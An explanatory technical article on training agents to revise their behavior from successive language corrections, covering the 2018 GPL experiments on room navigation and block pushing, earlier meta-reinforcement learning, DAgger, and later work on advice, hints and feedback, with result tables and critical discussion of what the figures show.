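# Agents trained to revise their behavior from successive spoken or written corrections

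## What a correction-following policy is and what it must work out

A correction-following policy is a neural network that controls an agent and changes the agent's behavior when a person says what it did wrong. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a simulated building or a language model working on a math problem. Developers first train the policy on many tasks. A person then gives it an instruction for a new task, watches what happens, and corrects it in ordinary words as often as necessary. The policy adjusts without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) were, as far as they knew, the first to train policies to do this, in *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*.

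*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of what such an agent must handle. A person tells a one-armed robot, "Put the scissors in the top drawer", and the robot goes to pick up the scissors while the drawer is still shut. The person stops it and says, "You should open the drawer first". The robot makes a new plan and reaches for the drawer, but its gripper misses the handle. The person says, "Move a little bit to the right", and then "a bit more", until the robot has a good grip on the handle and can open the drawer.

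The robot needs context to interpret each of these corrections. It can use the first only if it still has its own plan to compare the correction with. The second depends on whose right the person means. The robot can interpret "a bit more" only if it knows the previous correction and the movement that followed.

The first sentence, about the scissors, is the *instruction*: it names the task before the agent's first attempt. A *correction* is any sentence during or after an attempt that says how the behavior should change, and an *attempt* is one run at the task from start to stop. A series of attempts at one task with one fixed goal, with corrections along the way, makes up a *session*. (The literature is untidy here. "Episode" means a whole session in some papers and a single attempt in others.)

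A *policy*, finally, is the function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. An ordinary instruction-following policy can be written π(a | s, L): given the current observation s and the instruction L, it assigns a probability to each action a. A correction-following policy has a longer list of inputs,

π(a | s, L, τ₁, c₁, …, τₙ, cₙ),

where τᵢ is the record of attempt i and cᵢ is the correction that came after it. Some designs feed in the whole record, while others keep a running summary of it in the network's internal activations. Either way the weights are the same after the tenth correction as before the first, and only the inputs have grown.

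### The two loops

A network needs two learning processes, running at different speeds, to make good use of those extra inputs. In the slow one, *meta-training*, the developer repeatedly draws a task from a large collection, runs the agent through a session on it, and adjusts the weights slightly so that sessions of that kind go better. The fast one takes place within a single session, as attempts and corrections accumulate in the input. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, call the slow process the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop. In *meta-testing*, the agent faces tasks it has not seen and its weights stay fixed, so any improvement from one attempt to the next has to come from the inner loop.

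Since the goal changes from session to session, the outer loop gives little reward for memorizing the solution to any one task. It favors learning a general way to infer the current task from whatever input the agent receives.

The scheme predates its use with language. Duan, Schulman and colleagues, in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, both published it in November 2016. They used rewards (numbers that score how well the agent is doing) where later work would use corrections. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, and the square stands for doing it at two levels. Both groups used a recurrent network, whose activations carry over from one step to the next and so serve as a memory.

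At each step, the network of Duan and colleagues receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action, and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. Its activations persist from one attempt to the next and reset only when a new task begins. The outer loop trains the weights to maximize total reward over the whole session, so exploring slowly in the first attempt can be worthwhile if it shortens the second. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the need to explore is implicit in the objective.

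Duan and colleagues tested this in small mazes with a target whose location the agent didn't know. The agent had two attempts at each maze, and the test mazes were separate from the 1,000 it had trained on. In the best training run, successful paths averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, and the second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of the mazes. The agent's memory was imperfect, and it occasionally searched again for a target it had already found.

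An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain where the improvement comes from. They trained a network on pairs of slot machines with unknown odds, with a new pair every 100 pulls, and then tested it on 300 new sessions with the learning rate set to zero, so its weights could not change. The network lost less reward than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, though it did not match the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When the researchers removed only the reward from the network's input, it performed at chance. The network was therefore learning from rewards while its weights stayed fixed, because its activations in effect ran a learning algorithm that nobody had written.

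### What changes when sentences replace rewards

A correction gives the agent more information at once than a reward does. A low reward shows that an attempt was poor but not why, whereas "enter the blue room" specifies what to do next. Corrections are harder to interpret, however. A higher reward is better in every task, but the network has to learn which of the objects in front of it a sentence refers to, and often how the sentence relates to what the agent has just done.

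The outer loop still needs a measure of success that does not come from the corrections. Co-Reyes and colleagues used rewards to train an expert for each training task and had the learner imitate the experts' actions. Cook and colleagues used math and coding problems, where a program can check the final answer. The person can guide the agent with words alone only after meta-training.

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) train language models on dialogues with a simulated teacher that gives feedback only after a wrong answer. Any feedback therefore reveals that the last answer was wrong, whatever its wording, which is why they describe language feedback as an "augmented reward observation". An agent may do better on its second attempt because it understood the sentence, because it learned that the first attempt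 had failed, or simply because it got another try. An estimate of what the words contribute has to subtract the other two effects. Wang and colleagues could easily test the effect of rewards by removing that input. The equivalent test for language is to remove or reverse the sentence and keep everything else the same.

### Three things a correction can supply

Even when the words themselves do the work, they can do quite different kinds of work.

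A correction-following policy must work out which goal the person means. In one simulated task from Co-Reyes and colleagues, the instruction is for a gripper to move one block close to another. Many spots are close to the second block, but the person has one in mind. The correction "Move left of the white block" rules out most of the others. *Goal ambiguity* is the range of goals still compatible with everything the agent has been told, and such a correction reduces it.

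**Facts about the world.** In another of their tasks, the instruction is "Move green triangle to green square", and the agent stands in a building where every door is closed. What the person wants is clear, but the agent cannot see which room holds the triangle. The correction "enter the blue room" supplies this *missing fact*. Missing facts can also concern the agent's own body, as when the robot with the scissors had not taken into account that it could hold only one thing at a time.

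**How to move.** When that robot missed the handle, its goal and plan were right, but its gripper was a little too far to the left. This is an *execution error*, a failure in which the movement is wrong in size, direction or timing.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, give some idea of how common each kind of trouble is. They ran two vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a sentence into robot actions, on 90 simulated household tasks and sorted the instructions on which the models failed. About half of the failures were misunderstandings of the task. Told to take "the middle bowl", a model took the bowl in the middle of the camera image when the person meant the middle of the row on the table. In about another quarter, the model picked the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk. Execution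 errors made up 23% for one model and 22% for the other. In the few remaining cases, the model stopped after the first step of a multi-step task. A single annotator labelled the failures, so the shares are rough, and the categories do not match the three above exactly. Taking the can instead of the milk is perhaps best seen as a missing fact, while stopping partway through a task is a limit of ability that more information might not fix at all.

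The same study shows how far a correction can help without telling the policy anything about the goal. A person watches one failure and writes a sentence such as "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s". Software converts it into a short push on the robot's movements, and the VLA, which never receives the sentence, continues from where the push leaves the robot. On the task of putting a black bowl in the top drawer, 9 of 10 failed runs succeeded when retried with the push. Some of them might have succeeded on a second try without it, which Kwon and colleagues did not measure.

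The same wording can correct different problems. "Move a little left" narrows down the goal when the agent does not know where the block should end up, but it repairs a movement when the agent knows and has missed. A better way to sort corrections is to ask what else would have prevented the failure. If knowing the exact goal would have prevented it, the problem was goal ambiguity. If a map would have prevented it, the problem was missing facts. If the agent would have failed even with both, the problem was probably execution. A higher success rate after corrections is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the agent better understands what the person wants.

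Goal ambiguity also connects this subject to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Agents sometimes learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one that calls for much the same behavior as the true goal in most training situations but very different behavior in some new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed trained agents pursuing such goals. An agent that has learned to infer its goal from feedback in each session might be less likely to settle on a proxy.

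### Systems that are easy to mistake for this one

Several other kinds of system also respond to spoken corrections, and from the outside they can look much the same.

Some correction-following policies keep no memory of what the person said before. *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) trained a tabletop robot by imitation on hundreds of thousands of short recordings that people had labelled with commands. Its policy takes in recent camera images and the current command. By talking to the robot for a few minutes, a person can get it to arrange blocks into a smiley face. But the robot treats each phrase as a new instruction. Even after a hundred of them, the only information the policy has gained about the intended picture is what the blocks on the table show, so it can't finish the face if the person stops talking halfway.

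Other systems retain corrections by changing the weights. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, built a robot with a high-level policy that issues short verbal commands and a low-level policy that carries them out. A spoken correction temporarily overrides the high-level policy and also goes into a dataset that the researchers later use to retrain that policy. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes a system in which the user stops the robot and says how it could do better. The software then replaces the bad actions leading up to the stop with good ones and trains the policy on the result. Both systems improve in the kind of situation that people corrected. The lasting change comes from another round of training, which is not designed to make the policy adapt faster to the next series of corrections.

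*vSFT* (2026) is a borderline case. It uses a second network to turn verbal feedback directly into a small change to the agent's weights. That network is trained in advance across many examples, so the method has the usual outer loop. But its inner loop changes the agent's weights, whereas the inner loop of a correction-following policy in the strict sense leaves them fixed.

Some systems use language models that were not trained specifically to follow corrections. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) puts human feedback, along with a few worked examples, into the prompt of a frozen language model that plans a robot's next steps. For the robot with the scissors, Zha and colleagues also prompt a general-purpose language model to interpret the corrections, and they store what it extracts as text for later tasks. Such models lack the outer loop, though they can retain everything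 in a session. Even this difference is partly a matter of degree, because the text used to train language models contains many conversations in which people correct each other.

Experiments can test whether the outer loop is worth the trouble. Klissarov and colleagues gave hard problems to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, and many remained unsolved after several rounds of hints from a teacher that had the answers. Training on such dialogues brought Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly level with the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on one difficult set of math problems, while the same kind of training without the dialogue helped only slightly. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the gap may have narrowed.

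## The 2018 experiment: navigation and block pushing with scripted corrections

The first correction-following policies, developed by Co-Reyes and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, worked in two small simulations. The group called its method guided policies with language (GPL). In one simulation some facts are hidden from the agent, and in the other the goal is vague, so together they give an early idea of what corrections are good for. A program wrote every correction in the reported experiments. Such *scripted corrections* are easy to produce, and they are always accurate because the program has access to the goal.

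### The two tasks

The first task takes place in a building laid out on a grid, with six rooms, each behind a closed door of a different color. The agent has to fetch an object from one room and carry it to a colored square in another. It sees only the 7-by-7 patch of grid around it and can't see through walls or closed doors. Other objects and squares serve as decoys. An attempt lasts 100 steps, and at each step the agent can move in one of four directions, pick something up or drop it.

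Every task has five subgoals. For "Move green triangle to green square", the agent might have to enter the blue room, pick up the triangle, leave the room, enter the purple room and stop at the square. After an attempt, the program gives the agent the first subgoal it failed to complete as a correction. The agent then starts over, so it must repeat whatever it did right before.

The instruction leaves out only which room holds the object and which holds the square. The object comes in six colors and three shapes, the square comes in six colors, and the two can be placed in different rooms in 6 × 5 ways. This makes 3,240 possible tasks, of which Co-Reyes and colleagues used 1,700 for training. Each instruction fits 30 of the 3,240. During training, the agent met a typical instruction about 16 times, each time with a different pair of rooms, so it could not simply memorize where things were.

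In the second task, a simulated robot gripper pushes one of three movable blocks to a target spot on a surface with five fixed blocks as obstacles. The agent knows where all the blocks are but not where the target is. The instruction has the form "Move red block close to magenta block". The obstacle it names is either the nearest or the second nearest to the target, so the instruction gives only a rough idea of the target's location. After each attempt, the program picks at random from three kinds of correction. A directional correction might be "Move a little left" or "Move a lot down right", and a relational one might be "Move left of the white block". The third kind names the block to push, as in "Touch the red block". There are 1,000 of these tasks, including 750 for training.

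A poster by Co-Reyes and colleagues calls the room task "underspecified" and the block task "ambiguous", which is close to the distinction between missing facts and goal ambiguity. But many of the corrections supply neither a missing fact nor a clue about the goal. In a talk, Co-Reyes and colleagues showed a block-pushing session with the instruction "Move cyan block below magenta block" (slightly more specific than the form above). The agent succeeded after the corrections "Touch cyan block", "Move closer to magenta block", "Move a lot up" and "Move a little up". The first correction only repeats part of the instruction, as does "pick up the green triangle" in the room task. If such corrections help, they do so by showing the agent where its last attempt went wrong.

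### The network

GPL's network has three modules. The instruction module turns the instruction L into a short list of numbers, z_L. The correction module does the same for the history of the session. It takes each past attempt τᵢ together with the correction cᵢ that followed it, passes the pair through a small network f, and averages the results over all n pairs:

z_c = (1/n) · [f(τ₁, c₁) + f(τ₂, c₂) + … + f(τₙ, cₙ)]

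The policy module combines both lists with the current observation s and outputs a probability for each action, π(a | s, z_L, z_c).

The model is tiny by current standards. In the room task, the correction module keeps only every 25th state of an attempt and compresses those states into four numbers. It encodes the correction as another four, and f maps these eight numbers to 32. The network starts with no knowledge of English and learns the meaning of every word during training.

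Because f receives each attempt together with its correction, the network can interpret the correction in light of what the agent had just done, which is necessary for corrections such as "Move a little left". The average also works for any number of pairs, so a network trained with at most five corrections can accept ten. But averaging discards the order of the corrections. If the history contains both "Move a lot up" and "Move a little up", the network can determine which came last only from differences between the attempts. Each correction also has less weight as the session goes on, and the tenth makes up only a tenth of the average. The recurrent networks of Duan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by processing their history in sequence.

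### Training with an expert for every task

GPL learns by imitating experts, so the researchers first trained a separate expert policy for each task by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward that changes at every step. An expert needs no instruction because it does only one task. In the rooms, an expert lost a little reward for its distance from the next subgoal and gained 100 points for completing one. In block pushing, it lost reward for the distance from the gripper to the block and, with five times the weight, for the distance from the block to the target. According to the notes that accompany the software, *Code for running "Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning"*, there are 3,240 room tasks and 1,000 pushing tasks to train experts on, and the program checks that each expert succeeds before it trains GPL.

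The obvious next step, recording the experts at work and training the GPL network to predict their actions, often works poorly. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action once in 1,000 steps on the expert's own route. The first mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to go by and is likely to make more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that for an error rate ε and an attempt of T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as about T²ε. Over 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

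Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, and the expert labels every state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner then trains on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The training data therefore come to include states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T, as long as the expert can recover quickly from a bad position. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as asking "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and supplying a better action if not. A human expert would find this tedious, but Co-Reyes and colleagues used networks as the experts.

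GPL adds corrections to this procedure. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a training task and run the current policy on it with only the instruction.
2. Label every state of that attempt with the expert's action, and store the labels together with the instruction and the history that the policy had at the time.
3. Let the program write a correction for the attempt.
4. Add the attempt and the correction to the policy's input, run the policy again from the start, and return to step 2. Stop after five corrections.
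5. When all the training tasks have had their turn, retrain the policy on the stored labels.

Training took six such rounds in the rooms and nine in block pushing, or 30 corrections per room task and 45 per pushing task. The totals were 51,000 corrections for the rooms and 33,750 for block pushing, which would be impractical to write by hand.

The policy learns to use corrections because it can't predict the expert's actions, which serve as its training labels, from the instruction alone. For example, one expert heads for the blue room because the triangle in its task is there, while experts in other tasks with the same instruction go elsewhere. The policy can predict the first expert's route once its input includes the correction "enter the blue room".

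One weakness of this training is that the experts know where everything is, so they never search. Unlike the maze agents of Duan and colleagues, GPL has no incentive to explore. When the right room is unclear, training pushes it toward a blend of what the various experts would do, and none of them demonstrates opening doors to look inside.

### Completion rates

Co-Reyes and colleagues compared GPL with two other kinds of agent, also trained with DAgger. One received only the instruction. The other received full information in advance: all five subgoals in the rooms, or the right block and the exact coordinates of the target in block pushing. For the rooms, the completion rate is the fraction of the five subgoals that the agent completed. For block pushing, it is 1 minus the ratio of the block's final distance from the target to its initial distance, so 0.65 means the block ended up 65% closer.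 The main results are averages over five training runs, on tasks that were not in the training set.

| Agent | Rooms | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.075 | 0.64 |
| GPL, no corrections | 0.066 | 0.65 |
| GPL, 1 correction | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| GPL, 2 corrections | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| GPL, 3 corrections | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| GPL, 4 corrections | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| GPL, 5 corrections | 0.82 | 0.90 |
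| GPL, 7 corrections | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GPL, 10 corrections | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full information | 0.73 | 0.96 |

In the navigation task, GPL without corrections completes about one subgoal in every three attempts. The first correction raises this to 2.3 subgoals per attempt, which is close to what one would expect from telling the agent where the object is. The agent can then enter that room, pick up the object and leave, but it needs to know which room to go to next.

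Two corrections can be enough for the agent to complete a task. In one session, the agent went through the gray door and received a correction to enter the green room, where the purple ball was. On the next attempt, it picked up the ball but carried it into the blue room. After a second correction, to go to the red room, it finished the task.

Most sessions are probably less tidy. In another one from the talk, the instruction was "Move blue triangle to green goal", and the corrections were "Enter the blue room", "Enter the red room", "Exit the blue room" and "Pick up the blue triangle". Since the program always names the first unfinished subgoal, these corrections show that the agent did worse after its second attempt. It completed three subgoals on that attempt, two on its third and one on its fourth, before solving the task on its fifth. After the second correction it had all the facts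 it needed, so its later mistakes came from failing to remember them or act on them, and the last two corrections could have helped only with that.

The full-information agent knew all five subgoals from the start and completed 0.73 of them, while GPL reached 0.77 after four corrections and 0.82 after five. GPL can't have done better by knowing more about the task. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that it is easier to learn how one sentence should change behavior than how to carry out a long list. This seems plausible, but GPL also had more tries. It scored 0.82 on its sixth attempt, while the full-information agent, as far as the paper describes, had no earlier attempts to learn from.

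For block pushing, it helps to calculate how much of the gap between no corrections and full information GPL closes. If Cₙ is the completion rate after n corrections, the share closed is

Gₙ = (Cₙ − C₀) / (C_full − C₀).

The first correction closes 0.15 of the 0.31 gap (0.96 − 0.65), or 48%. Five corrections close 0.25, or 81%, and ten close 97%. The first correction closes more of the gap than the next four combined. This may be partly because the program picks the kind of correction at random, so a session can easily include one that adds nothing new.

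These percentages mix what the agent has learned about the goal with how well it pushes blocks and whatever it gains from trying again, so they are not shares of the uncertainty removed. In the rooms, the same formula gives 59% for the first correction and 114% after five, and no agent can lose more uncertainty than it had. The measure still gives a rough upper limit on how much the ambiguity matters in block pushing. The instruction alone gets the block 65% of the way to the target, and knowing the exact spot adds about another 31 points.

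Extra corrections can also do harm. In one failed session, the agent had nearly solved the task after two corrections. The third and fourth corrections were to go near the green block. The agent changed its path to do so, and the block then obstructed its way to the target.

### How much of the gain comes from the words

Co-Reyes and colleagues ran two comparisons that help separate the effect of the sentences from the effects of having extra attempts and of knowing that the last attempt failed.

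In the first, the researchers kept the method the same but gave the agent each attempt's total reward instead of a sentence. This version performed poorly in the rooms but reasonably well in block pushing, and they concede that scores or simple preferences might be an alternative to language in tasks of that kind. Block pushing is the task with a truly ambiguous goal, yet at least some of GPL's improvement there does not depend on language. That improvement may still depend on information about the goal, because a score that rises as the block approaches the target is a clue to where the target is.

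In the second comparison, the researchers varied the kind of correction given in the rooms. Besides the usual corrections, they tried directional ones, such as "goal room is southwest", and yes-or-no ones, such as "you are in the wrong room".

| Kind of correction | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next subgoal | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Directional | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Yes or no | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
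| Mixture of all kinds | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The yes-or-no row is the study's best evidence that the content of a correction matters. Those agents had as many attempts as the others and were told that they had failed, yet they barely improved. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain how the other agents reached 0.56 and 0.82 in the rooms.

However, 0.09 is also much lower than it needed to be. With six rooms, an agent that tried a different one each time and remembered the answers would know where the object was after at most five wrong guesses. It could then enter the room, pick up the object and leave, for a score of 0.6. The policy did not learn to use the information in "you are in the wrong room", probably because the experts go straight to the right room, and imitating them gives no practice in working by elimination.

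The same problem probably makes corrections look more valuable than they are. In the rooms, the instruction-only agent scored 0.075. An existing instruction-following network by Misra and colleagues scored 0.067 with the same instruction, so GPL's design does not explain the low score. But Co-Reyes and colleagues trained both agents by imitating experts who never search. An agent trained to explore could open doors until it found the object, and so find out for itself some of what corrections now supply. Without such an agent in the comparison, it is hard to say how much of the rise from 0.066 to 0.46 requires a correction.

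The researchers also did not test how GPL responds to false corrections. If it followed one to the wrong room, this would show directly that it acts on the meaning of the words.

### What the agent needs to remember

Co-Reyes and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, removing parts of the input one at a time to find out which ones the policy relies on. They did this only in the rooms.

| Input to the policy | After 1 | After 2 | After 5 |
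|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| No instruction | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| No record of past attempts | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Only the latest correction | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Removing the instruction lowers performance by only 0.03 after five corrections, because the corrections repeat everything in it. "Pick up the green triangle" names the object, and "go to the green goal" names the destination. What the agent does in the rooms is therefore closer to following directions as they arrive than to gradually refining its understanding of an initial instruction.

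Removing the past attempts lowers the score slightly more, by 0.05. "Enter the blue room" means the same thing whatever the agent did before, so the agent has little reason to use its past attempts. They should be essential for "Move a little left", which makes sense only in relation to where the block ended up. Such corrections occur in block pushing, which the published ablations do not cover. The study therefore does not directly test whether GPL can interpret a correction by comparing it with its own behavior, which is what most clearly separates a correction from a new command.

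The agent's performance drops most when it keeps only the latest correction. After five corrections, this version completes 0.63 of the subgoals, compared with 0.82 for the full version, and its second correction lowers its score from 0.49 to 0.44. Co-Reyes and colleagues observed that it tended to forget what it had done and undo its progress. This makes sense because every attempt starts from the beginning. If the latest correction is "enter the purple room", the agent still has to fetch the triangle first, but it no longer has the correction that gave the triangle's location.

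Memory of earlier corrections therefore accounts for 0.19 of the final 0.82. Lynch and colleagues' tabletop robot works without such a memory, but its task is easier in one respect because the blocks stay where the robot left them between commands, which preserves its progress.

Even the full version of GPL can forget a step it completed on an earlier attempt. In one failed session, it fetched a green ball from the purple room, then received a fourth correction, to take the ball to the green goal. On the next attempt, it set off without picking up the ball. The researchers suggest using more varied corrections during training and giving a different correction when the agent fails to understand the first. Their script could not rephrase corrections, so an agent that failed at the same subgoal twice got the same sentence both times.

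### How far the results carry

GPL kept improving when given more corrections than it had received in training. Between the fifth correction and the tenth, its completion rate rose from 0.82 to 0.86 in the rooms and from 0.90 to 0.95 in block pushing. The researchers expect the gains to keep shrinking.

They also tested it on objects that they had left out of training. The training tasks might include green squares and blue triangles but no green triangles. After five corrections, GPL completed 0.75 of the subgoals, compared with 0.82 in the ordinary test. The full-information agent dropped further, from 0.73 to 0.57. This gives some support to the idea that single corrections generalize better than long lists of subgoals. But the novelty was modest, because training had covered both "green" and "triangle" and only the combination was new. The ordinary test tasks were even more familiar,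 since every room, object and color in them appears in training, as do more than half of the 3,240 possible combinations. Both tests therefore give little evidence of how the agents would handle a new building, a new kind of object or a task with a different structure.

A reinforcement learning agent that learned each test task from scratch, using the reward, needed more than 1,000 attempts to match what GPL achieved in about five. Training the agent on the other tasks first helped, but it still needed more than 1,000 attempts. With enough attempts, the agent that learned from scratch eventually outperformed GPL.

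This comparison leaves out the attempts used for meta-training. The experts learned with the same algorithm and the same reward. If each also needed about 1,000 attempts, the 1,700 experts for the rooms took some 1.7 million attempts before GPL's own training began. GPL would then save attempts overall only after it had been used on about as many new tasks as it had trained on. This matters a great deal for a physical robot but hardly at all in a simulator, where attempts are easy to run and a person's time is the scarcer resource. Needing an expert also limits which tasks GPL can train on, since someone must first write a reward function for each kind of task and find a policy that solves every instance of it. Klissarov and colleagues later avoided needing experts by training language models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

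GPL doesn't retain what it learns in a session, so to repeat a task later, the agent needs either the old corrections in its input or new ones. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) aimed to remove this dependence by training a second policy on the behavior that advice had produced, so that it could do the task without advice.

The last limitation is the language, which the program generates from a fixed grammar and Co-Reyes and colleagues call "fake language". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) found that most work in the area at the time used sentences generated from simple templates with a small vocabulary. It also notes that a system without help from a pretrained language model can't cope with synonyms or paraphrases it never saw in training. GPL, which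 had no such help, learned what "enter the blue room" means from thousands of sessions with that exact wording, and a person who said "try the blue door" would be using words it had never learned.

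## Other simulated agents taught with advice, hints and feedback

GPL was a small network that learned from one scripted teacher with a fixed set of phrases. Researchers have since trained simulated agents with other learning methods, other kinds of advice and more varied wording, and in most cases the advice helped. But it helped for different reasons, often ones that have little to do with uncertainty about what the person wants.

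### Advice when the goal is already clear

Watkins and colleagues wanted to teach agents new tasks with less human effort. They model the setting as a *coaching-augmented Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task in terms of its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward. The augmented version adds coaching functions that each give the agent one form of advice about what to do next while it is learning. The advice can be an action ("move left"), a waypoint, or a subgoal such as "Open the blue door".

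The agent learns in two phases. In the grounding phase, it practices simple tasks by reinforcement learning and earns rewards for following the advice. This produces a policy q(a | s, L, c), where c is the latest piece of advice. In the improvement phase, a coach guides this policy through a new task, often a harder one. A second policy, π(a | s, L), then learns to imitate the resulting behavior without seeing the advice, so that the agent can do the task alone. This last step is called *advice distillation*.

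Some advice was too hard to learn by trial and error. For example, a simulated four-legged robot made little progress with waypoints. Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the policy on an easier form of advice first, then taught it to produce the same actions from the harder form. Agents also learned much faster from a waypoint's position relative to their own than from its map coordinates, although a single subtraction converts one into the other.

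To estimate the effort saved, the researchers counted each piece of advice, reward or demonstrated action as one unit of supervision. In a simple maze, their method needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations did, and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning. These totals include the grounding phase. The method saved enough supervision to offset that phase after four new mazes, though the four-legged robot might need many more.

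A unit is a crude measure of effort, because a click takes less time than a sentence. In a small trial with three people per condition, half an hour of coaching in a grid world called BabyAI produced slightly less successful agents than half an hour of demonstrations with the arrow keys. In two of the four-legged robot's mazes, the distilled policy also stopped improving well short of the near-perfect success that ordinary reinforcement learning reached with a million units.

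None of this advice reduces goal ambiguity. In the mazes, the agent's input includes the target's position and a map of the walls. In BabyAI, the agent can see the whole grid, and the instruction describes the target. In both cases the agent could in principle work out the entire route from this information, so the advice mostly saves it from planning that it has not yet learned to do. The policy also sees only the latest piece of advice, so information from the coach doesn't accumulate as it does in GPL.

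### Comments on the last step and directions for the next

Hints can supply facts that an agent misses when it sees less of its surroundings. Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, built HomeGrid, a simulated house in which the agent sees only the 3-by-3 patch of grid around it. The agent has 100 steps to complete as many tasks as it can, such as finding a bottle or opening a trash bin. The researchers tested three kinds of scripted hint: where things are, how to open a bin, and corrections. The only correction is "no, turn around", which the script can give when the agent has just moved away from the object it needs.

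Dynalang, an agent from Lin and colleagues, learns what hints mean by predicting what will happen next. They argue that it is hard to learn a direct link from sentences to actions when the right action depends on the situation. If someone says "I put the bowls away", an agent cleaning up should move on to the next chore, while one serving dinner should get the bowls. But in both cases the sentence helps predict that the bowls are in the cabinet. Dynalang therefore trains a *world model*, a network that at each step predicts the next observation and reward from an image, a piece of text and the latest action. Its policy then trains on sequences that the world model generates. For "no, turn around", the useful prediction is presumably that the reward lies back the way the agent came.

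Dynalang scored higher with each kind of hint than with instructions alone. R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning agent without a world model, also learned to use the corrections, but its score fell as the language became more diverse. Prediction therefore seems to matter more for descriptions than for corrections, though Lin and colleagues trained each agent only twice. HomeGrid's corrections are also an easy test of language, because their wording never changes and a fixed signal such as a beep would work just as well.

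In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Xi, He and colleagues (2024) tried richer feedback in HomeGrid and three other simulations: household tasks in text form, a message-delivery game and a robot arm. *Hindsight* feedback is a comment on the agent's last action ("You have gone to the wrong direction"), and *foresight* feedback is advice on what to do next ("Turn back"). Software produces both using an expert program that chooses a good action for every step. The agent learns from recorded runs that contain deliberate mistakes and recoveries. Its input includes the last 10 to 12 steps and the feedback at each one, so the agent can combine several corrections within an attempt.

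Across the four simulations, agents trained without language scored 38% on average, while agents trained with both kinds of feedback scored 48%. The HomeGrid scores below come from tests in which each agent received the kind of language it had trained on.

| Feedback | HomeGrid score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.235 |
| Hindsight | 0.260 |
| Foresight | 0.305 |
| Both | 0.325 |
| Both, in varied wording | 0.472 |

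Foresight unsurprisingly helps more than hindsight, since it usually states the expert's next action. An agent can follow that instruction without knowing what the task is.

Hindsight helps more when fewer alternatives remain once the agent knows it was wrong. Xi and colleagues forced agents to make a mistake in HomeGrid and checked how often their next action matched the expert's. After a move in the opposite direction to the right one, an agent trained with hindsight matched the expert 46% of the time, compared with 38% for an agent trained without language. When the agents had picked something up instead of putting something down, or the reverse, the figures were 42% and 37%. There are three ways to open a bin, so learning that one was wrong still leaves two, and hindsight made almost no difference (25% against 24%). GPL's agents had the same trouble with "you are in the wrong room", which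 left five rooms to choose from.

### Sentences compared with rewards

In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) tested whether feedback in sentences does more than tell an agent whether it was right, by comparing it with numerical rewards triggered by the same events. The agent works in a version of BabyAI, and its input includes the whole attempt so far, with all the feedback. It learned by imitation from about 12,000 recorded runs of each training task, two-thirds of which included random mistakes that a planner then corrected. A script comments when the agent picks up a right or wrong object, or when it tries something impossible, such as walking through a closed door.

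The researchers then tested the agents, with fixed weights, on tasks that differed from the training tasks in specific ways. For example, an agent might have to fetch a yellow ball when yellow balls had been neither goals nor distractions in its training. The ranges in the table cover different versions of each agent.

| Feedback | New color and shape combinations | Goals on the left (new) | All tests |
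|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15–17% | 3–5% | 33–39% |
| Rewards | 69–70% | 20–21% | 66% |
| Sentences | 68–70% | 14–15% | 63–64% |
| Both | 70–72% | 18–20% | 64–65% |

Feedback made a very large difference, but it hardly mattered whether it came as sentences or rewards. Compared with rewards, sentences did worst when the goal was an object on the left, a location excluded from the training goals. McCallum and colleagues suspect that the agent had trouble connecting spatial words to what it saw. If so, it may also struggle with corrections such as "Move a little left".

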